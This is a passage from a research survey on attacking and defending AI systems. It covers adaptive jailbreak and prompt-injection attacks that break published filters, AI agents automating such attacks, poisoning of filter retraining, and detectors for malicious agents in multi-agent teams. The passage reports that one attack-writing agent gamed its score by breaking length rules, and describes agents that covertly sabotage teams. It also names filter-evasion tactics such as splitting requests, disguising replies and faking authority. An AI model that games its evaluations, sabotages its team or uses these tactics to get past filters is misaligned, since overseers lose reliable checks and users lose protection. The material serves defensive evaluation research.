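Call a detector robust at distance *ε* for a clean image *x* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every image within *ε* of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at half the distance. Given an image *x̂*, the classifier works as follows:

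1. Run the detector. If it accepts *x̂*, return its label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search all images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved *x* by at most *ε*/2 to produce *x̂*. The search always finds something, because *x* itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever image *x*′ it finds satisfies

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

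The detector never gives a wrong label within *ε* of *x*, so the label is correct. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid words are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

The search in step 2 is too slow for the proof to provide a usable classifier, but Tramèr uses the proof to check whether published claims are plausible. One detector's reported results implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. If that is true, there is a slow classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Either the detector was a breakthrough in classification or its designers tested it against weak attacks. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied improvements of this kind.

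The argument assumes that unlimited computing time would not by itself make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr gives evidence that robustness is limited by a lack of training data rather than computation, but this is unproven. Passing the check is also only weak evidence that a detector works. The Odds are Odd was one of the two that passed, although Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

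Detection could still help under the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier had 66% accuracy at a distance of 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0. A detector could therefore plausibly reach 66% at 1.7, where the classifier alone would score between 10% and 30%. Tramèr also proves the converse, so such a detector exists, but it is slow and would reject or mislabel about a third of clean images.

The proof requires a true distance, one for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which are stickers that cover part of a picture, does not qualify. The theorem is also of little use for a single message that the sender can replace entirely, because there is no small *ε*. It applies to a whole set of messages if distance means the number of messages replaced. A filter that reliably detects up to two corrupted senders would then imply that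 there is a procedure, though a slow one, that reaches the right decision despite one corrupted sender.

### AI systems that write the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do that analysis. It contains 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and writes a program to alter the images. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The table includes later results from the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

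| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research defences, and in 20 of those cases it never got the code into a form it could attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library. But the agents also failed at the analysis, and never found a way around obfuscated gradients that misdirected the search. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

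Each attempt to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At the lowest price and a 13% success rate, breaking one research defence would cost about $4. This work had previously taken an expert's time.

Simple gradient searches outperform people at attacking image models, but Nasr and colleagues found that automated attacks on language models were slow and often worse than expert humans. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to improve the search methods themselves. The agents started with more than 30 published methods and repeatedly wrote a new one, ran it and studied the result. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a language model that filters messages by judging whether they are safe. The best new method got 80% of 40 unseen harmful requests past it, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. Another method, developed on unrelated models, succeeded every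 time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best existing method succeeded 82% of the time even after tuning.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned known ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier methods. When one ran out of real improvements, it began to game its score, for example by using a longer attack text than the rules allowed. These tricks did not work on new targets, so a tester who relies on such agents has to check their results on cases the agents have not seen. The attacks also require the target's parameters, which a corrupted team member may well have.

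Automating attacks does not always make them much stronger. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for language-model agents, reports that an automated attack tool called AutoDojo barely improved on the original attacks on one benchmark. The paper leaves AutoDojo out of its results because it was too weak a test, and notes that the finding applies only to that tool and model. Image researchers still rely heavily on AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of the main robustness ranking. A fixed set makes defences easy to compare, but it is not adapted to the defence under test.

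Unusual filters lose some of their protection when attacks become cheap to adapt. Few attackers will bother with a filter that a single team uses if breaking it takes an expert several weeks, but they can afford to study every filter they meet if an agent can try to break one for a few dollars. Defenders can run the same agents before they freeze a filter, and *Claudini* proposes this as the minimum test for any new defence.

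In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents take turns rewriting attacks and defences for eight generations, once for a self-driving car and once for a walking robot. The defenders found repairs that restored the task in particular cases, but the experiments did not show that the defences would hold against an attacker that kept adapting.

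## Twelve language-model defences tested with fixed and with adaptive attacks

An attacker can change a pixel in an image slightly, and the gradient shows which way to change it. Text is made of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that gradient methods therefore work less well on text, and that there are far too many possible texts to search exhaustively. The best-known gradient attack needs 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens. People writing attacks by hand still find stronger ones than programs do, partly because they use persuasion and long conversations, which are hard to turn into a number that a program can maximize.

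Adaptive tests take more work for text than for images, and many designers have skipped them. Instead, they test a new defence on a fixed list of old attacks or briefly run a generic search program. Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

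Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers out of a model. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, which arrive in text from a third party. Like a message filter in a team of agents, a prompt-injection filter checks incoming text before the agent acts on it.

### Four ways to search for an attack

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. An attacker with less access can send inputs and see the probabilities of the possible outputs. An attacker with the least access sees only the final output. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power at every level because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break.

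Each of their four methods repeats a cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them and using the best to write new ones.

- Gradient search looks for token changes that make the desired output more likely. They used it on only one defence and consider it unreliable for text.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds. The scores from many such sessions serve as its reward.
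- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of earlier attempts. One language model rewrites the promising ones, and another rates the results from 1 to 10, so the search can tell a near miss from a hopeless try. It gives up after 800 queries.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know which defence they faced, if any.

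The reinforcement learning attacker did badly at first against a defence called Data Sentinel. About midway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly improved them until they succeeded. A tester who had stopped the training early would have concluded that the defence was strong.

Seven of the defences and one specially trained model ran on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent uses tools to handle email, calendars, chat and travel. The adaptive tests used 80 combinations of a user's task and an injected task. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the remaining two defences ran on benchmarks from their designers' papers.

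### Instructions, training and hidden checks

The table covers the eight defences that are not filters. The figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro where a defence can protect any model. A dash marks defences tested on other benchmarks. For these, the comparison is with the designers' own results.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
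| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective instruction | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model on injections | 5% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | – | over 80% |
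| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 0% | 89% |

For the first two defences, Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks and above 95% for adaptive attacks. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, which let through only 5% by itself. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of fixed attacks only from 30% to 28%, so even a test with fixed attacks would have shown that it did little.

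They also conclude that such instructions make a model no more robust. This is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, on which adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. They expect a larger search would close most of this gap, but did not run one.

The three trained models learned from attacks generated with fixed rules or weak searches. The new attacks often got past them by imitating messages from a higher authority. For image models, only training that generates new attacks as the model learns has given lasting protection. Researchers have since tried this with agents that use tools.

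MELON and Data Sentinel both rely on the attacker not knowing something. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction must have come from the text it read. Even without any information about MELON, the attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3 70B. With the paper and the code, it succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points.

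### Four filters

A filter of this kind is a separate classifier, usually a language model much smaller than the one it protects. If it flags text, the system withholds that text or replaces the agent's answer with a standard refusal. The approach is appealing largely because the protected model needs no changes.

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard were all built this way. Each is a small language model trained further on a mixture of ordinary text and known attacks, so it has learned what earlier attacks looked like, as Xue and colleagues' detector had. The fourth filter, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

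The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, and the last is the median number of queries the search needed when it succeeded.

| Filter | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
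| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard and Model Armor stopped hardly any of the fixed attacks, so they did not need an adaptive attacker to expose them. PIGuard is the clearest case of a misleading static test, since it blocked every fixed attack and still let 71% of the adaptive ones succeed. (The Protect AI figures leave out tasks in which the filter had mistaken the secret that the attacker wanted for an attack, and removed it.)

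PIGuard was the most robust of the four, but it lowered the share of completed tasks by 35 percentage points while lowering the adaptive attacker's success rate by 29. Changing the model would have been a better trade-off. GPT-5 Mini with no filter completed 72% of tasks, and adaptive attacks on it succeeded 75% of the time. With PIGuard added, GPT-5 Mini completed 54% of tasks, and adaptive attacks succeeded 49% of the time.

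Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially reduced the agent's usefulness, but their own figures show that PromptGuard was an exception. On Gemini, the agent completed 72% of tasks with PromptGuard and 74% without it. On GPT-5 Mini, it completed slightly more tasks with PromptGuard than without it. This is probably because PromptGuard blocked so little.

Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes and contained nothing obviously harmful. A classifier can't determine from the note alone whether the user's company has the procedure the note mentions. Blocking all such notes would also block the legitimate ones. This is again the problem of a plausible message in the wrong situation, and more examples of old attacks would not solve it.

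Contest participants also produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters, but their success rates are hard to interpret. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it, and the pattern was the same for Protect AI on most models. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to make an agent easier to fool. More likely, people of different skill attempted the two versions, or had already practised on one before trying the other. The more useful result is that at least one participant succeeded in every challenge.

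Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers. They doubt that stacking several filters would solve the problem. They say their attacks kept working against combined filters, but they report success rates only for individual filters.

### How far the result reaches

The evolutionary search needed few queries. Against every filter on Gemini, half of the successful searches took 46 queries or fewer, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. But each query requires access to the defended system, and a stranger who sends dozens of failed injections to a company's agent may attract attention. A corrupted team member could instead practise on its own copy of the filter.

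The results also can't be used to rank the defences. The benchmarks differ, and even on AgentDojo each search was a single run of a method whose results vary a lot between runs, so a difference between 90% and 94% means little. The finding applies to defences that try to recognize or resist malicious text, not to every kind of defence. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the injections would have failed by design in most scenarios.

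Human attackers outperformed the automated search as a group, but not always individually. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, people collectively succeeded in all of them, while a single run of the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

### What the attacker learns from each response

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference, measured how much an attacker gains from seeing responses. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model, the defender, does a job such as answering support tickets, while another, the attacker, writes part of the text it reads. The attacker wins if the defender's output breaks a stated rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier ones,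 but the defender starts afresh each time. Three models played both roles in 945 contests, with no separate filter.

In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and in 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, the success rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising when the contests ended.

More rounds also give attackers more tries, so the increase alone doesn't show that they learned anything. To separate learning from extra tries, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers no memory of earlier rounds. On three scenarios, attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests and those without it won none, though both had 15 attempts.

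Most of what the attackers learned applied only to the model they had attacked. When the researchers replayed the text from successful contests, it worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against a different one. A fixed collection of attacks gathered from one model will therefore make most other models look safer than they are.

Giving the defender a memory also helped. In another test on three scenarios, attackers won 57% of contests against a defender without memory and 31% against one that remembered the conversation. The attackers' instructions had been written for a defender without memory, so the 31% may be too low. But when the researchers rewrote the instructions to suit a longer conversation, the attackers' success rate fell further, to 15%.

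One added instruction also held up better than the instructions in the twelve-defence study. It told the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%, even though the attacker could adapt for 15 rounds. In two scenarios, the instruction stopped all attacks that relied on false authority, but it had no effect in the scenario about leaking a password. The samples are small, and an attacker with hundreds of rounds might have found a way past the instruction.

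### Deployed classifiers and the attacker's working hours

AI companies often judge their own filters by how much work it takes to beat them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two Anthropic filters, one for the user's request and one for the model's reply. Language models generated the training examples from written rules about what is permitted, so the company can change the rules and generate new examples. The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for most forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic reports that participants in a public contest found one. The filters increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

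In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past separate request and reply filters by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces or having the model disguise its reply. Their new filter reads the reply in the context of the request. Attackers who get past the filter using disguise may also receive worse answers, since two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%.

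They then reduced the amount of computation the system needs. A simple calculation on the protected model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Paid testers attacked four versions. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

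| Version | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with internal activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one vulnerability per 53,000 attempts in the first version and one per 198,000 in the last. If the last version had been no better than the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different models, and the questions and prizes changed between versions.

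Results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the expert time needed to find them rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart, at least for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well on both models. Automation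 can also undermine expert hours as a measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In July 2026, Anthropic published figures on prompt injection for filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. An attack program had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. For Claude Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, the filters reduced the share of successful attempts from 17.4% to 4.1%. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 26, because an attacker with 200 tries needs just one to work. For the newer Opus 5 with extended reasoning, the filters reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4.

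These tests were only partly adaptive, because the attack program had trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models. Jain and colleagues found that attacks often fail when used against another model. An attacker trained directly on Opus 5 and its filters would probably do better, though nobody can tell from these figures how much better.

Strong filters still block legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but says the company chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity and that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests.

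### Retraining after each new attack

A company that can't block every attack can still limit how long each one works. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak. They showed the defence one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each kind, and the researchers retrained a filter on these and ordinary requests. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of attack, and by a factor of more than 15 for modified versions that the filter had not seen.

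The modified versions simulate attackers who adapt, but the researchers chose the modifications in advance. Nobody searched for an attack against the retrained filter, so the factor of 15 comes from a static test. The method also assumes that the company can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is too late if a single success does serious harm.

Retraining makes the attacker's search time matter more. Suppose an attacker needs *F* hours to find a new attack, and the defender needs *R* hours to notice it and retrain. If the two keep taking turns, the attacker has a working attack for this share of the time:

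$$\frac{R}{F+R}$$

If the defender takes 10 hours to respond, an attacker who needs 10 minutes has a working attack 98% of the time, and one who needs 7 hours has one 59% of the time. Slower attacks and faster retraining therefore reinforce each other. These percentages are too low if attackers share their discoveries or keep several attacks in reserve.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find injections that work on the company's browser agent before real attackers do. It can test each idea in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI uses the attacks it finds to train new versions of the agent and improve the surrounding safeguards. It aims to make attacks steadily harder and does not expect to solve the problem completely. It gives no success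 rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders cannot judge how much harder attacks have become.

Retraining also gives attackers a new target, because their attempts can influence the training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers can use prompt injection to corrupt the examples a retraining system generates. It also shows that corrupting 1% of these examples can make a filter block nearly all harmless requests of a chosen kind or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that carry a hidden signal.

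## Anomaly detectors for teams of language-model agents

A filter that processes one text at a time cannot determine whether a plausible office note is true. A detector has more evidence when a team of agents works on the same question, because it can compare each agent's messages with the others'. Mitchell and colleagues' consistency filter did this for robots with overlapping views. Several newer detectors do it for language-model agents that exchange text over a few rounds and then settle on an answer.

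### From a conversation to a graph

These detectors treat the team as a graph. Each agent is a node, and arrows run from each agent to the agents that read its messages. The arrows may form a chain, a tree, a star or a random pattern. A small language model called SentenceBERT turns each agent's reply into a vector, and replies with similar meanings get similar vectors. A graph neural network then combines the vectors of connected agents, and the detector uses the result to compute an anomaly score for each agent.

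G-Safeguard, an early detector for agent teams, learns from conversations labelled to show which agents were malicious. BlindGuard needs only conversations among honest agents and scores an agent by how far it departs from them. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which also needs no labelled attacks. XG-Guard adds a vector for every token, because an agent can hide a malicious instruction in a few words of an ordinary reply.

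XG-Guard averages the vectors *h<sub>i</sub>* of all *N* agents to get the theme of the conversation, and an agent's score is its distance from that theme:

$$p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i,\qquad s_i=\mathrm{dist}(h_i,p)$$

The detector scores whole replies and tokens separately, then adds the two scores, weighting the token score by its covariance with the reply score. The token scores show which words made an agent look suspicious, although they sometimes point to punctuation marks.

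The theme is a good reference only if most agents are honest. Suppose each vector is a single number, 0 for honest agents and 1 for malicious ones. With three malicious agents among eight, the theme is 0.375, so honest agents are 0.375 away from it and malicious ones 0.625. With four of each, every agent is 0.5 away, so the scores can't separate the two groups. With five malicious agents, the honest ones are farther from the theme and look like the anomalies.

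During training, XG-Guard learns to match each agent to the theme of its own conversation and not to the theme of another, so an honest agent in the wrong conversation stands in for a malicious one. This training should work better against an attacker who changes the subject to steal data than against one who stays on topic and gives a wrong answer. The results only partly fit that expectation, since XG-Guard did very well against misused tools and worst on commonsense questions, but also did well on arithmetic.

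### Three attackers, three flags

When a detector flags an agent, the system cuts that agent's links and the others continue without it. Pan and colleagues tested this on six datasets and four patterns of links between agents. The attacks altered an agent's instructions, misused its tools or put false records in its memory. The table gives averages over all 24 combinations of dataset and link pattern. AUROC is again the chance that a malicious agent scores higher than an honest one, and attack success is the share of agents whose output was malicious or wrong after three rounds.

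| Detector | Needs labelled attacks | AUROC | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.2% |
| BlindGuard | No | 78.2% | 16.5% |
| XG-Guard | No | 95.5% | 11.1% |
| G-Safeguard | Yes | 98.6% | 10.3% |

XG-Guard performs nearly as well as G-Safeguard without using any labels. The XG-Guard paper says the detector's AUROC exceeds 90% in every setting, but the reported results include 87.1% and 89.8%. Some of the remaining attack success is probably ordinary error. On commonsense questions with agents arranged in a chain, G-Safeguard ranked every attacker as more suspicious than every honest agent, yet 19.7% of outputs were still malicious or wrong.

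The tests always flag the three highest-scoring agents. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up it shares with Pan and colleagues as eight agents and three attacks, so the number of flags matches the number of attackers. Someone defending a real team would not know how many attackers there were. If all eight agents were honest, the same rule would cut off three of them, a false alarm rate of 37.5%.

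XG-Guard's AUROC figures are consistent with scoring these yes-or-no flags over 60 such conversations. If they were calculated that way, the lowest figure, 87.1%, means that XG-Guard caught 151 of 180 attackers, missed the other 29, and cut off 29 honest agents instead.

### Reading activations instead of text

Detection is harder when the detector has to choose its own threshold. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran G-Safeguard without fixing the number of agents it flagged. On commonsense questions, its AUROC was still 94%, but it caught 82% of malicious agents and wrongly flagged 20% of honest ones.

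Their own detector, AcMAS, ignores the text and reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers produce as it writes. AcMAS takes the vector *h* from the last layer at the last token of a reply and scales it to length 1. The average of such vectors over known honest runs is the reference *μ*, and the anomaly score is

$$\delta = 1-\Big\langle \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},\,\mu\Big\rangle$$

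AcMAS flags an agent if *δ* exceeds 0.12. Instead of cutting the agent off, it moves the activations towards the reference and has the model write the reply again:

$$\tilde h = h+\lambda(\mu-h),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\delta-0.12}{0.35-0.12}$$

The correction *λ* cannot exceed 1. At a score of 0.20, AcMAS moves the activations about a third of the way toward the reference. At 0.35 or more, it replaces them with the reference.

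This method needs no graph, which helps when agents act whenever a task is ready rather than in fixed rounds. In that setting, a detector trained on graphs of complete rounds has to work on graphs unlike its training data. The table shows averages over five tests with the model GPT-OSS-20B. F1 combines the share of malicious agents caught with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

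| Detector | F1, fixed rounds | F1, no fixed rounds | Attack success | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 88% | – |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 22% | 78% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 13% | 83% |
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 3% | 98% |

The advantage in finished tasks is largest when every agent has its own job. In one test, five agents split the work of finding documents and combining evidence. Using G-Safeguard to cut off suspected agents reduced the share of finished tasks from 96% to 68%. A task counts as finished if the team produces any answer, right or wrong, but Xu and colleagues report that AcMAS also restored accuracy almost completely on three datasets.

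The paper's figures don't support its claim that graph detectors struggle because modern attacks imitate the form and style of honest messages. G-Safeguard's F1 was 0.74 and 0.71 on the two attacks designed to blend in, higher than the 0.69 it scored on manipulated tool results. Difficulty in setting a threshold is at least as likely an explanation.

AcMAS raises false alarms too, in 4% to 7% of checks on honest agents. Eight honest agents over three rounds need 24 checks, so at a 5% false-alarm rate there is a 71% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. A false alarm does less damage than cutting an honest agent's link, because an agent just over the threshold gets only a small correction. The larger limitation is that the defender has to run the model to read its activations, so AcMAS cannot check an agent that an outside party hosts.

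### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard assess an agent by what it has already written, which is too late if it has just sent out private data. SAIGuard checks each message before the recipient reads it. A graph neural network estimates how the message would change the state of each agent and of the whole team. A second network, trained only on honest traffic, reconstructs those states, and SAIGuard treats a large reconstruction error as an anomaly. It blocks suspicious messages from outside. If an attacker has altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard asks the sender to write it again.

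Across four kinds of attack, Shi and colleagues measured an average success rate of 34.6% with no defence, 16.5% with XG-Guard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. Most of the difference between the two defences came from attacks that put false records in memory, which succeeded 39.0% of the time against XG-Guard and 3.4% against SAIGuard. SAIGuard's simulation of how messages spread probably explains little of this difference, because removing it lowered F1 on the memory attack only from 98.7% to 96.0%. Acting early may therefore matter more than simulating the consequences.

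### Agents that hide their intent

Many of these attacks involve an obviously false record or a strange instruction. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, instead studied agents that undermine a team while appearing to cooperate. They compared four kinds of these agents, putting one agent in each team. On programming problems, the most damaging kind cut the accuracy of a team without a coordinator from 84% to 51%. Another kind barely affected accuracy but wasted effort. On general-knowledge questions, it made a team without a coordinator use 68% more text.

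The detector AgentXposed has a language model rate each agent's apparent personality, watch for changes and ask the agents follow-up questions. Its F1 scores, out of 100, were between 65 and 81 for agents that hid their intent, and above 89 for two openly malicious kinds in teams with a coordinator. Agents that wasted effort were the hardest to find, and AgentXposed caught only 56% to 64% of them. The harm an agent does does not always match how easy it is to catch. All the detection tests used general-knowledge questions, while the worst damage occurred in programming.

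Xie and colleagues state that such agents easily evade existing defences, but their detection experiments compare only versions of AgentXposed with different personality models. They report no results for G-Safeguard or any other graph detector.

They also tested ways to handle a suspect agent. Removing it raised accuracy by around ten percentage points in several settings but lowered it on programming problems, presumably because the team had one fewer agent to do the work. On those problems, reminding the suspect agent of its role and task raised accuracy by two to four points. This agrees with the AcMAS result that correcting an agent can preserve work that removing it would lose.

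### Two detectors in a recommender system

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard had done well on small teams answering questions. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) rebuilt them for a simulated film recommender in which 100 agents represent users and 50 to 200 represent films. User agents rate films and update their memories, and the film agents' descriptions change in response. The researchers corrupted a quarter of each group and measured how far planted ideas spread among the rest.

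G-Safeguard reduced the spread among user agents in every configuration. It made almost no difference among film agents when each user saw one film at a time or when the catalogue was largest. BlindGuard helped user agents moderately in most configurations but did little for film agents except with the smallest catalogue. Hu and colleagues suggest that BlindGuard struggles because user agents all have the same number of contacts, while the number varies widely among film agents.

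The result is weaker evidence about the original detectors than about the general approach, because the researchers had to change how G-Safeguard builds its graph and replace part of BlindGuard's network. They also did not test statistical significance across repeated runs. But they trained G-Safeguard on labelled data from the new setting, so old training data alone does not explain its poor results for film agents. The attacks came from earlier work and were not tuned to either detector.

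### Detectors that keep learning

Honest language-model agents change when they get new tools or tasks, like the robot teams whose retraining made their old filter useless. Attackers change too. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that updates itself after every round of use. One part models normal behaviour and changes slowly. A second part, a group of three graph networks, learns about attacks ten times as fast, with a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier attacks. A third part labels an attack "unknown" if it resembles none of the known kinds.

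The test ran for 100 rounds, of which the first 30 were stable. From round 31 to 70, a new attack variant appeared every five rounds while honest behaviour also shifted. The last 30 rounds introduced kinds of attack that were new to the detector. The table gives attack success for altered instructions on commonsense questions. INFA-GUARD was the strongest fixed detector in the comparison.

| Detector | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 | Unseen kinds caught |
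|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 65.3% | 73.8% | 0% |
| INFA-GUARD, trained once | 23.3% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| INFA-GUARD with simple updates | 22.5% | 29.8% | 40.5% | 19.3% |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1% | 24.5% | 28.5% | 61.8% |

Updating clearly helped, and OpenEvoShield still flagged only 4.8% of honest agents in the last phase. However, its attack networks learn from the correct answer after each round, so they depend on labels that a deployed team may not have, as does the filter of Xue and colleagues.

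As with a rolling history, a patient attacker might shift what OpenEvoShield treats as normal, which is a running average *μ* of the vectors *z* that represent each round's graph:

$$\mu_t=(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{t-1}+\alpha z_t$$

The published rule includes rounds in which an attack took place, and the rate *α* rises when traffic departs from the norm. The basic rate is 0.0001. At that rate, the average moves 1% of the way towards a lasting change in behaviour in 100 rounds and 63% of the way in 10,000. The experiment was therefore far too short to show whether an attacker could shift the average. The average could hardly have followed the changes in honest behaviour at that rate either, so other parts of the system probably did most of the adapting.

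AcMAS updates its reference much faster in teams with fixed rounds. Each new round contributes 30% of the reference, so after two rounds about half of it is new. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might shift the reference gradually, but argue that this would be difficult because the attacker would have to avoid setting off an alarm for a long time. They propose updating only from agents that the detector considers normal. AcMAS already does this, but it doesn't protect against changes too small to be flagged.

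A safer method is to rebuild the reference occasionally from runs that the operator knows to be honest. Xu and colleagues found that 50 to 100 runs were enough after a change of task. Without automatic updates, detection may be somewhat less accurate. In one test with fixed rounds, removing them lowered F1 from 0.95 to 0.87, although AcMAS scored 0.93 with a fixed reference in teams without rounds.

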